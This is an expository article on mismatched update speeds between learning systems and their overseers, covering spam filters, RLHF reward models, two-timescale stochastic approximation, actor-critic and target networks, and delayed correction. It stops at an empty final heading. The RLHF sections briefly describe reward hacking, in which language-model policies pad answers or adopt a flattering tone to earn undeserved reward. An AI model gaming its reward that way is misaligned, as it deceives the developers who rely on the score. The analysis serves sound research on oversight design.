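# Mismatched speeds between a learning system and the process correcting it

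## A learner, its overseer and the speed of each

Many learning systems are corrected by something that is itself changing. A language model in training produces answers, and a second model scores them. A company releases a chatbot, and a security team looks for ways to misuse it and tries to block them. A regulator writes rules for an industry, which then redesigns its products. Each party updates at its own speed, so a correction may arrive after the behaviour has changed, or so early that it responds to something that happened by chance.

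The *learner* is the system that someone wants to correct. The *overseer* is the process that evaluates the learner and changes its incentives, data or permissions. An overseer can be a person, an institution or another trained model.

### A spam filter and its spammers

An email provider might retrain its spam filter on the first of each month, while spammers rewrite their messages every day. The spammers are the learner and the filter is the overseer, even though the filter is the one that uses machine learning, because the roles depend on who corrects whom. The filter determines which messages reach an inbox, and so which tricks work.

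Suppose that on the 3rd a spammer finds that the filter cannot read text inside an image. The trick works until the next retraining, about four weeks later. Spammers who revise their messages daily can make more than twenty-five revisions in that time, each time keeping the versions that get through. The provider then trains the new filter on a month of mail, much of which nobody sends any more. Daily revision is a realistic assumption. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, a post in a 2018 series by the Google anti-abuse researcher Elie Bursztein, reports that 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on a given day differed from those it had blocked the day before.

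Machine-learning researchers call the general problem *concept drift*. The joint distribution of inputs and correct labels changes, and a working detector slowly becomes obsolete, as *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) describes for phishing emails. Spam is a special case because spammers change their messages in response to the filter. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) reserves the term *adversarial drift* for changes that depend on the classifier in use and aim to defeat it. Since the filter also changes in response to the spammers, one can treat the two as players in a game.

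The *update interval* is the time between two successive changes by the same party. It can also be measured in learner updates, so the filter's interval is a month, or about thirty rewrites by the spammers. The *lag* is the delay between a behaviour and the correction that responds to it. A short interval does not guarantee a short lag. If a provider retrains every day but its staff need two weeks to label new mail, a new trick goes uncorrected for 14 to 15 days, or 14.5 on average. If another provider retrains every thirty days on labels that arrive immediately, the lag is anything from zero to thirty days, or 15 on average. The average lags are nearly the same, although the first provider updates thirty times as often. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, likewise notes that in systems that collect data and train at the same time, the frequency of synchronisation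 does not by itself describe the end-to-end delay.

The *exposure window* is the time during which someone can exploit a flaw before its fix takes effect. It can be longer than the lag, because a flaw may exist for a while before anyone exploits it. *Gain* is how strongly a correction changes the learner per unit of observed error. A filter that permanently bars a sender after one complaint has a higher gain than one that slightly lowers the sender's reputation. *Staleness* is how much the learner has changed since someone produced the data or the evaluator now training it. It is greatest on the last day of the month, when the filter still reflects mail from before the last thirty rewrites.

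The speeds can also be reversed, so that the filter updates every hour on users' "report spam" clicks and the spammers change their methods once a month. A new trick then works for only an hour or two. The spam hardly changes for the rest of the month, but the filter keeps updating on the last hour's clicks. Some of those clicks are misleading, because people report mailing lists they joined but have lost interest in. Spammers also submit false feedback. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes groups that reported masses of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary, with at least four large attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. He advises against any direct loop from feedback to penalty, and recommends first assessing whether the feedback is authentic. Part of the problem is gain, not speed, since a monthly filter that trusted every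 click would also go wrong. But speed still matters, because there is little time to check the clicks when the filter updates every hour.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The same two roles appear in the training of language models. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a system by trial and reward. Researchers call the system a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the rewards are based on human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

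Developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then have it write several responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer, which is often much easier than asking them to write an ideal answer. On these choices the developers train a *reward model*, which scores outputs in place of people. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

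$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences count: if one adds ten points to every score, the predicted choices stay the same.

*Policy optimisation* follows. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

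$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If every response the policy gives has become twice as probable as it was under the reference, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The number $\tau$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

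It makes sense to penalize the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned model, because the reward model's training pairs came from that model. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that data. The policy is the learner and changes at every training step. The reward model, with the people behind it, is the overseer, and in the standard procedure it does not change during the run. It becomes more outdated as the policy moves further away, and the KL penalty limits this.

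Developers can also *refresh* the reward model by retraining it on the learner's current outputs. They may need to do this even if the policy has not exploited the reward model. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become closer in quality, and an evaluator trained on data from before the improvement may rank them poorly, according to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026). The policy's own training data can also become stale. *On-policy data* comes from the version of the policy now in training, and data from any earlier version is stale to some degree.

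The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the quality developers want but cannot observe directly. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward through a flaw in how developers measure it, instead of by doing the task well. Length is a common example in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Raters tend to favour longer answers, the reward model learns this pattern, and policy optimisation then produces padding. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit can also be present from the beginning, or can raise the proxy score without changing quality, and that a test that looks only for falling quality would miss these cases.

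### Why calendar time is a poor measure of speed

Retraining a spam filter every month is slow if spammers rewrite their messages daily, but fast if they do so once a year. The retraining interval alone doesn't show how much the learner, here the spammers, changes between corrections, which determines how much of the overseer's information still applies.

The simplest fix is to measure delay in learner updates. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines delay as $n - s$, where $n$ is the current policy's version number and $s$ is the version number of the policy that generated the data. If version 40 trains on responses from version 36, the delay is four, however long those updates took.

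But updates differ in size, so Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, distinguish *policy lag*, the age of the data-generating policy in learner updates, from *policy drift*, the distance between its output distributions and the learner's. Four small updates can leave the learner almost unchanged. Developers can limit drift without changing the update schedule, for example by adding a KL penalty that pulls the learner towards the policy that generated its data, as Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) do in *Regularized Score Centering*. They also note that the distributions can differ even without an update, because the software that generates text and the software that trains on it may use different numerical precision and so assign different probabilities to the same word. Developers can also set a fixed KL target for each update and adapt the learning rate to meet it. *CriticHack*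 (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, does this so that policies training on different rewards change at similar rates.

The weakness of KL divergence is that it treats all movement alike. Wang and colleagues give the example of a policy that adopts a flattering tone, a shift that may barely change the divergence but still earn a lot of undeserved reward. Similarly, a general measure of distance would barely register a spammer's swap of one character in a web address. So it also makes sense to ask how much harm the learner does between corrections. A flaw that lets through ten messages a day for a month is less serious than one that lets through a million in an hour, even though the first flaw's exposure window is about seven hundred times as long. People probably care most about harm, but it often comes to light late, and an overseer that waits for it has already been too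 slow. Updates and KL divergence are cruder guides, but they are available earlier.

### A slow overseer and a fast one

When the overseer is slow, the learner adapts to a fixed target for a long time. The extreme case is *timescale separation*, where one of two coupled processes moves so much faster that it nearly settles between moves of the other. The spammers then get close to their best reply to this month's filter well before the month ends. Any flaw in the filter stays open until the next update, which gives someone plenty of time to find it. An unchanging reward model poses the same problem. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

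A fast overseer can fail by reacting to noise. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes telling true drift from noise as a particular challenge for filters, and short intervals between updates make this harder. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If an overseer updates a hundred times as often and uses only the data since its last update, each correction rests on a hundredth of the data and has about ten times the random error.

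If an overseer changes its standard every five updates, a learner that needs fifty updates to adapt will never finish. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) gives a related theoretical result for agents modeled with a memory and a policy. When teaching runs on about the same timescale as memory, the agents' memories become distorted and stop depending on their policies, and a faster teaching rate no longer implies faster convergence to the long-run goal.

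A subtler problem arises when a quick, shallow signal outweighs a slow, better one. User ratings arrive within seconds, while evidence about whether the advice was any good may take months. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, model a learner with two channels, one that absorbs feedback at rate $\alpha_{\text{fast}}$ and one that absorbs the truth at rate $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$. After the world changes by an amount $\Delta$, the channels differ at time $t$ by

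$$\text{gap}(t) = \Delta\left(e^{-\alpha_{\text{slow}} t} - e^{-\alpha_{\text{fast}} t}\right).$$

If feedback is twice as fast as truth, the gap peaks at a quarter of $\Delta$. If it is ten times as fast, the gap peaks at about 70% of $\Delta$. The gap vanishes when the rates match, but two equally slow channels can both be wrong for a long time. The model describes a single learner without a separate overseer. In both cases, though, anyone who acts on the fast channel alone will, for a while, act on something other than the truth.

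Neither direction of mismatch always causes failure. Bursztein's series notes that new malicious attachments are mostly variations on recent attacks, so a filter that generalises well can block many it has not seen before. A slow overseer also gives the learner a stable standard to settle on, which helps if the standard is sound. Speed is harmless when the signal is reliable or the gain is low, and it is sometimes the obvious remedy. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on the arms race with spammers, lists a faster deployment cycle among the possible defences.

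These mismatches occur in asynchronous reinforcement learning, where a model trains on data from its own earlier versions, and in RLHF, where developers choose when to refresh the reward model. They also occur when companies train on live users' reactions, when security teams patch jailbreaks and software flaws, and when regulators revise rules for AI or car emissions. Some proposals would narrow the gap by slowing AI development rather than speeding up oversight.

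## Stochastic approximation with a fast part and a slow part

The mathematical theory of coupled processes with different speeds grew out of *stochastic approximation*, a family of methods for solving equations from noisy measurements. The theory gives conditions under which a fast process and a slow one both settle. Either the overseer or the learner can be the fast one, but in a given system the conditions may hold for only one of these arrangements.

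### One process with noisy measurements

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the first such method in 1951. Suppose someone wants the number $\theta$ for which $f(\theta) = 0$. They cannot compute $f$, but they can measure it with some random error. The method moves $\theta$ a little in the direction of each new measurement:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + a_n\big[f(\theta_n) + \xi_{n+1}\big],$$

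where $\xi_{n+1}$ is the error and $a_n$ is the *step size*. For example, an email provider might want to know what share of its users' spam reports are genuine. Its staff check one report at a time, record a 1 or a 0, and move their estimate by $a_n$ times the difference between the result and the current estimate. If the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate is simply the average of the results so far.

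The Robbins–Monro conditions on the step sizes are

$$\sum_n a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition ensures that the estimate can correct any initial error. Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on violate it, and in the spam example they would leave about 29% of the initial error permanently uncorrected. The second condition keeps the total effect of the noise finite, so late errors have little effect. Steps of $n^{-s}$ satisfy both conditions if $s$ is greater than 1/2 and at most 1.

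A constant step violates the second condition. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) bounds the mean-squared error in this case by the sum of a term for the initial error, which shrinks exponentially, and a term proportional to the step size, which remains. With a constant step of 0.1, the variance of the provider's estimate never falls below about 5% of the variance of a single result, but the estimate keeps adapting. If the true share changes after a million reports, the estimate will reflect the change within a few dozen reports with a step of 0.1, but will take a very long time with a step of one millionth. An overseer whose learner keeps changing therefore has good reason to accept some permanent noise.

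The usual way to analyse these methods is to replace the noisy updates with a smooth curve. When the step sizes are small, the errors largely cancel over many updates, and $\theta$ approximately follows the ordinary differential equation (ODE) $\dot\theta = f(\theta)$, where time is the sum of the step sizes so far. If every solution of the ODE converges to the same point, $\theta$ should converge there too under the noisy updates.

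### Two processes with different step sizes

Now suppose there are two unknowns, and the right value of each depends on the other. One could hold the first fixed, run the second until it settles, move the first slightly and repeat. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, point out that this is sound but requires longer and longer waits between moves of the first variable. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed an alternative in which both variables move at every update but with very different step sizes:

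$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\big[h(x_n,y_n) + M_{n+1}\big], \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + b_n\big[g(x_n,y_n) + M'_{n+1}\big].$$

Here $M$ and $M'$ are noise. Both step sequences satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and $b_n/a_n$ tends to zero, so $x$ is fast and $y$ is slow. For instance, if $a_n = n^{-0.6}$ and $b_n = n^{-1}$, the slow step is about 1/16 of the fast one after a thousand updates and about 1/250 after a million.

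The fast variable keeps up because its step sizes eventually become much larger than the slow variable's. Over a stretch of updates in which the fast step sizes add up to a fixed total $T$, the slow ones add up to at most $T$ times the largest value of $b_n/a_n$ in that stretch. Since this ratio tends to zero, $y$ eventually hardly moves during such a stretch, and $x$ approximately follows $\dot x = h(x,y)$ with $y$ held constant. If this equation has a single stable equilibrium $\lambda(y)$, then $x$ gets close to it. When $y$ eventually moves a little, the equilibrium also moves a little, and $x$ closes the new gap before $y$ has gone much further.

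Next take a much longer stretch, over which the slow steps add up to $T$. The fast steps add up to far more than $T$, so $x$ has had time to settle near $\lambda(y)$ for every value of $y$ along the way. One can therefore put $\lambda(y)$ in place of $x$ in the slow equation:

$$\dot y = g(\lambda(y), y).$$

If this reduced equation has a single stable equilibrium $y^*$ that attracts every starting point, the pair converges to $(\lambda(y^*), y^*)$ with probability one. Because the reduced equation includes the fast variable's response to $y$, it can be stable even if $y$ would diverge with $x$ held fixed.

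Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the assumptions behind this argument. The functions $h$, $g$ and $\lambda$ must be *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Otherwise a tiny change in $y$ could move the equilibrium far away, and $x$ would have to start converging again. The noise must average zero given the past, and its variance must grow no faster than the squared size of the variables. Both variables must also stay bounded, which Borkar assumes but researchers usually have to prove separately for each algorithm.

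Some general methods exist for proving boundedness. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) shows that a single process is bounded if the origin is a stable equilibrium of an associated ODE. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) proves boundedness for two processes using an energy-like function that decreases along the solutions. That proof also allows for systematic measurement error and noise whose variance grows over time.

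### Actor-critic learning, and what happens when the speeds are reversed

The best-known use of the theory in reinforcement learning is the *actor-critic* method. The actor is the policy, and it is the learner. The critic is its overseer and estimates the policy's *value function*, which is the expected total future reward (or penalty) from each situation, with later amounts discounted. The actor then shifts probability towards actions that are better according to these estimates.

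In the standard actor-critic method, the critic is fast, so the policy hardly changes while the critic evaluates it, and the actor always works with a nearly correct evaluation of its current policy. Vidyasagar cites actor-critic methods as a case where the coupled ODE is unstable if both parts run at the same speed but stable if the speeds are far enough apart, so convergence here depends on the separation.

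This arrangement imitates *policy iteration*, a classical procedure that alternates between fully evaluating a policy and improving it. Suppose a machine has an expensive mode that costs 2 a day and a cheap mode that costs 1 a day, and each day's costs count 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. Policy iteration might start by evaluating the policy of always using the expensive mode, which costs 20 in total. Using the cheap mode today and the expensive mode afterwards would cost $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$, so the procedure switches to the cheap mode. It then evaluates the new policy, which costs 10 in total and is optimal.

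Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, studied what happens when the actor is fast and the critic slow. Because the critic's estimates are nearly fixed, the actor has time to move almost all its probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost. The critic then updates towards the cost of that action plus the discounted estimate of later costs. This imitates *value iteration*, another classical procedure, which never fully evaluates any policy. In the machine example, value iteration starting from an estimate of 0 gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches the same answer of 10.

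Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that this "critic-actor" algorithm converges to within any chosen distance of the optimal values. The result is approximate because the algorithm caps the policy's parameters, which keeps every action's probability strictly between 0 and 1. A higher cap gives a closer approximation. The actor's and critic's step sizes need not be far apart. One permitted pair, $\log(n+2)/(n+2)$ for the actor and $1/(n+1)$ for the critic, differs by a factor of only about fourteen after a million updates.

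They also compared the two algorithms on problems with 400 to 10,000 states, storing a separate value for each state, and found them on par in accuracy and computing effort. They regard their tests with approximated values as less conclusive because other factors, such as multiple equilibria, affect the outcome. The reversal has one theoretical drawback. When the policy is nearly fixed, the critic's update is essentially linear, which justifies simple linear approximations of the value function, but a fast actor removes this justification. This loss matters less now that most developers use neural networks, for which the linear theory doesn't hold.

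*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) extends the method to average rewards and approximate values. Its actor converges to a stationary point of a function whose gradient is the true gradient plus an error from the critic's approximation. Separating the speeds removes the error caused by lag, but not the error that arises when the critic cannot represent the correct values.

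A slow overseer does no harm in this case because the critic keeps receiving the true costs of whatever the actor does. Because of discounting, each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, so the reduced slow equation is stable. A reward model that stays fixed during training is not corrected in this way.

### An illustration in which the overseer must be faster

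A small invented example shows a case where the order of speeds does matter. Let $p$ be the amount of exploitation of some flaw and $w$ the overseer's estimate of it, both measured as deviations from a background level, so that they can be negative. Exploitation spreads by imitation, and the overseer pushes back in proportion to its estimate:

$$\dot p = \beta(p - kw), \qquad \dot w = \alpha(cp - w).$$

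The learner's speed is $\beta$ and the overseer's is $\alpha$. The overseer detects a share $c$ of the exploitation and acts on its estimate with strength $k$. Once the estimate has caught up, the strength of the correction per unit of real exploitation is $kc$.

The behaviour depends on the eigenvalues of the system's matrix, which are the solutions of

$$z^2 + (\alpha - \beta)z + \alpha\beta(kc - 1) = 0.$$

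Disturbances die out only if both eigenvalues have negative real parts, which requires $kc > 1$ (the correction is stronger than the spread) and $\alpha > \beta$ (the overseer is faster than the learner).

Take $kc = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and start with $p = 1$ and $w = 0$, so that the overseer has not yet noticed anything:

| Overseer's speed $\alpha$ | Eigenvalues | First peak of $p$ | What follows |
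|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.30 and −7.70 | 1.03 | Smooth decay |
| 2 | −0.5 ± 1.32i | 1.18 | Oscillation that shrinks to about 9% of its size each cycle |
| 0.5 | 0.25 ± 0.66i | 2.23 | Oscillation that grows about elevenfold each cycle |

In the last case, the overseer is still increasing its pressure when exploitation is already falling. It pushes $p$ well below the background level and relaxes too late, so the next outbreak is larger. An overseer slightly faster than the learner is enough for stability, but some oscillation remains until $\alpha$ exceeds about 5.8.

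A stronger reaction does not make up for a slow estimate. The condition $\alpha > \beta$ does not depend on $k$, and raising $k$ when $\alpha = 0.5$ only makes the growing oscillation faster. If $kc = 0.5$, exploitation grows however quickly the overseer updates, because the overseer reacts too weakly even when its estimate is almost exact.

Konda and Tsitsiklis's stability assumption for linear systems explains the difference from the critic-actor case. It requires the fast part to be stable with the slow part held fixed, and the reduced slow equation to be stable too. With a fast overseer, $w$ settles at $cp$ and the slow equation becomes $\dot p = -\beta(kc-1)p$, which is stable when $kc > 1$. With a fast learner, $w$ is nearly constant and $p$ moves away from its equilibrium at $kw$, so the overseer has no settled state to respond to. A fast actor does settle, on the action that is best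 under the critic's current estimates. Before reversing two speeds, one should therefore check whether the newly fast process would settle with the other held fixed.

### Target networks: slowing an evaluator on purpose

Developers sometimes slow down an evaluator that is too fast. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning trains a value function by moving the estimate for one state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. These targets depend on the value function itself, so every update changes them too. Training can diverge when developers combine TD learning with approximated values and *off-policy* data, which come from a different policy than the one under evaluation. Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*.

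A *target network* is a copy of the value network that developers use to compute the targets and update only occasionally. Between updates the targets stay fixed, so training the main network is an ordinary fitting problem. Here, the main network is the learner and the target network is an overseer with a deliberately long update interval. In *Finite-Time Analysis and Restarting Scheme for Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Doan (2019) notes that TD learning with a target network can be written as a two-timescale method.

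Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) explain in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* that target networks can reduce the effects of a badly conditioned Jacobian of the TD update. This Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in the parameters changes the next update. They prove convergence even for off-policy data and nonlinear networks, given mild regularity conditions and a well-tuned target network update frequency.

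The refresh interval matters because waiting too long between refreshes slows learning. Suppose a single state always gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself, with a discount factor of 0.9, so its true value is 10. If the target network starts at 0 and the main network fits each target fully, the successive estimates are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, the same sequence that value iteration gave for the machine. Each refresh removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 refreshes. If the main network needs 100 updates to fit a target but developers refresh the target network every 10,000 updates, about 99% of the training is wasted.

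Slowing the evaluator also doesn't help if the settled answer is wrong. Suppose all rewards are zero, the approximation forces a second state to have twice the value of the first, and the data contain only moves from the first state to the second. With the same discount factor, fitting the first state to its target multiplies its value by $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ at every refresh. The estimates grow without limit, although the true values are zero. Refreshing before the network has fully fitted its target makes each jump smaller, but the estimates still grow. Any convergence guarantee must include conditions on the problem that exclude this case.

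### The 2026 stability theorem

Borkar's 1997 analysis assumed that the noise in each update was independent of earlier noise. This is unrealistic in reinforcement learning, where the noise is *Markovian* because an agent's next situation depends on its present one. A run of similar situations can repeatedly push the estimates in the same direction, so it is harder to prove that they stay bounded.

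Earlier proofs assumed independent noise, dealt with only one process, or used *projection*, which moves the variables back into a fixed region whenever they leave it. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves boundedness and convergence for two coupled processes with Markovian noise and no projection.

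Their main new step is an inequality. In each run there is a constant $K$ such that, for all $n$,

$$\|x_n\| \le K\Big(1 + \max_{i \le n}\|y_i\|\Big).$$

The fast variable $x_n$ can never be much larger than the largest value the slow variable $y_n$ has reached so far. Most earlier proofs compared $x_n$ with the current $y_n$, a stronger requirement that could not be established in this setting. Given the weaker bound, it is enough to show that the slow variable cannot grow forever. On the slow timescale, $x$ is close to its equilibrium, and the reduced equation pulls large values of $y$ back towards zero.

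They also reject an earlier claim of the same result by Chandak and colleagues, whose proof assumed that a process with a bounded mean square must itself stay bounded. As a counterexample, let $x_n$ equal $\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise, independently each time. The mean square is always 1, yet almost every run contains infinitely many spikes of ever greater size. Likewise, an average-case guarantee for an overseer does not by itself bound what happens in a single run.

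The authors apply the theorem to TDC, a TD method that avoids the deadly triad by training a second set of parameters on a faster timescale to correct the gradient. They prove that a version with *eligibility traces*, which spread credit over recently visited states, converges for off-policy data and linear value functions. They leave actor-critic methods and target networks to future work. The theorem gives no rate, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how long convergence will take.

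### Choosing the two step sizes

Other results do give rates, and they show a trade-off between noise and lag. Suppose the fast variable has a constant step $a$ and the slow one a constant step $b$. Increasing $a$ lets more noise into the fast variable but reduces its lag behind its target. If the target moves by about $b$ per update and each update closes a fraction $a$ of the gap, the gap stops growing when $a \times \text{gap} = b$, so the lag is about $b/a$ and the squared lag is about $b^2/a^2$.

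Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, prove that once the effect of the starting point has faded, the mean-squared errors of both variables are at most of order

$$a + \frac{b^2}{a^2}.$$

The noise term is at least as large as the lag term when $b \le a^{3/2}$. Ignoring constants, for $a = 0.01$ this means a slow step of at most 0.001. Raising the slow step to 0.005 increases the lag term to 0.25, which is 25 times the noise term. Cutting it to 0.0001 makes the lag negligible but does not reduce the noise, and the slow variable takes ten times as long to move the same distance as it would with a step of 0.001.

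Doan finds the same balance for steps that shrink over time. In linear systems with Markovian noise, setting the two kinds of error equal gives $b_k = a_k^{3/2}$, for example $a_k = k^{-2/3}$ and $b_k = k^{-1}$. The mean-squared error then falls at least as fast as $k^{-2/3}$, up to a constant. Halving the error at that rate takes about 2.8 times as many updates, versus twice as many for an ordinary single process whose error falls as $1/k$. Doan also proposes restarting the step sizes at intervals, which removes the effect of a bad starting point faster and keeps the steps from becoming impractically small.

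In linear systems, a slow enough process largely averages out the noise of the fast process it is coupled to. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024) show in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* that, with constant steps, the variance of each variable depends only on its own step size, although both variables keep a systematic bias that depends on the two step sizes together. Lamouri and colleagues prove that nonlinear systems do not, in general, average out the noise this way. They construct an example in which the slow variable's mean-squared error stays at least of order $a$, the fast step size, however small the slow step size $b$ is. Slowing a regulator or a reward model further would not help in such a system, because the remaining error comes from fluctuations in the fast variable.

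Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, explain where this error comes from. Suppose the fast variable fluctuates evenly around its equilibrium. If the slow variable responds in proportion, upward and downward fluctuations cancel over time. If it responds to their absolute size, both push it the same way, and a bias remains. For slow steps of order $1/k$ and fast steps of order $k^{-s}$, with $s$ between 1/2 and 1, the slow variable's mean-squared error is at most of order

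$$k^{-1} + k^{-s(1+\rho)}.$$

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the nonlinear part of the response is. The convergence rate is the slower $k^{-s}$ when $\rho = 0$, as with a sharp kink like that of the absolute value, and $1/k$ for every permitted $s$ when $\rho = 1$, as with a smooth quadratic response. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no better rates can be guaranteed without changing the algorithm.

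Under the formula, an $s$ close to 1 gives a rate of nearly $1/k$ even with a kink, which fits Vidyasagar's result that the error can fall faster than $t^{-\eta}$ for any $\eta$ below 1. But it also keeps the two speeds close together for a very long time. With $s = 0.95$ and equal initial steps, the slow step is still half the fast one after a million updates. A good long-run rate is therefore little evidence that the speeds are well separated during the period when someone uses the system.

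Two papers change the algorithm instead. Sarkar and Aggarwal add a third process, at an intermediate speed, that estimates the bias so that the slow update can subtract it. This restores the $1/k$ rate in their simplified model, but in most real systems one cannot observe the bias directly. Zeng and Doan (2024), in *Fast Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Gradient Method with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, average the noisy measurements before either variable uses them. Both step sizes can then shrink as $1/k$, and for well-behaved objectives the error also falls as $1/k$. The best known rate for the standard method without extra smoothness assumptions was $k^{-2/3}$. A wide gap between the speeds is therefore partly a way of coping with noise, and reducing the noise can reduce the need for the gap.

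### Where the theorems stop

Deep networks are the clearest gap, because most of these theorems require the fast process to have a single equilibrium at each setting of the slow one, and a neural network usually has many. Borkar's 2024 paper covers this general case but reaches a weaker conclusion. The fast process may keep moving or settle in any of several states, and the slow process follows an average over this behaviour. More than one average may be possible, so the theory gives only a set of directions in which the slow process might move, and two training runs with identical step sizes could end in different places.

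The classical theorems don't cover constant step sizes, because they require steps that shrink and a ratio of slow to fast step sizes that tends to zero. A company that refreshes its reward model every thousand updates, or a regulator that revises its rules every five years, has a ratio that stays roughly fixed. The results of Lamouri and colleagues cover constant steps, but they assume that the variables stay in a bounded region and that the fast variable is pulled towards its equilibrium at least in proportion to its distance from it. The constants in their bounds depend on properties of the system that are usually unknown. The bounds therefore show how the error changes when a step size is halved, but not whether a tenfold difference in speed is enough for a particular product. Konda and Tsitsiklis let the ratio go to zero for the same reason, since the ratio that would suffice depends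 on functions that are typically unknown.

An adversarial learner breaks a different assumption, that the slow process has a point to converge to. Lamouri and colleagues simulate a slow variable that always moves away from the fast one tracking it, at a nearly constant speed. The tracker's mean-squared error stays at about $b^2/a^2$. It was the same for $a = 0.01$ and $a = 0.5$ at the same ratio $b/a$, so it depended only on how much faster the tracker was. Spammers who look for a new trick after every change to the filter are in a similar position, except that they can also increase $b$ by working faster. The simulated variable reacts only to the tracker's current position, whereas a strategic learner may anticipate the next correction.

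Finally, every update in these schemes uses the other variable's current value. Real corrections often use data from an earlier version of the learner, and this delay can destabilise a system whose step sizes would otherwise be safe.

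## How delay and step size together cause collapse in asynchronous reinforcement learning

A correction that relies on old measurements can overshoot. Suppose an overseer wants to bring an error $x$ to zero, but each measurement arrives $d$ updates late. At every update the overseer subtracts $k$ times the newest measurement it has:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - k\,x_{n-d}.$$

The gain is $k$ and the lag is $d$. The error dies out from every starting point if and only if

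$$0 < k < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}.$$

Without delay, the limit on the gain $k$ is 2, because each update multiplies the error by $1-k$. A gain of 0.5, for example, halves the error each time. The same gain fails with a delay of ten updates. If the error has been 1 for some time, two updates bring it to zero, but the overseer keeps receiving measurements of 1 and subtracts 0.5 nine more times. The error reaches −4.5 before the overseer receives any measurement that reflects a correction, and later swings are larger.

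The limit on the gain $k$ comes from substituting $x_n = z^n$, which gives $z - 1 = -kz^{-d}$. At the edge of stability the error oscillates without growing or shrinking, so $z = e^{i\omega}$ for some frequency $\omega$. Comparing the angles of the two sides gives $\omega = \pi/(2d+1)$, and comparing their sizes gives $k = 2\sin(\omega/2)$. With a delay of one update the limit is 1, and at exactly that gain the error can repeat the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. The limit is about 0.15 for a delay of ten and 0.077 for a delay of twenty, so doubling a long delay roughly halves the tolerable gain.

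In continuous time the equation becomes $\dot x(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$, which is stable when $0 < k\tau < \pi/2$ (about 1.57). The product $k\tau$ is the amount of correction the overseer applies, per unit of error, before it sees any result. A gain of 0.1 per day with a lag of 20 days gives a product of 2, so the swings grow. Halving either number reduces the product to 1, which makes the system stable, but it still overshoots unless the product is at most $1/e$ (about 0.37).

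### Why language models train on old responses

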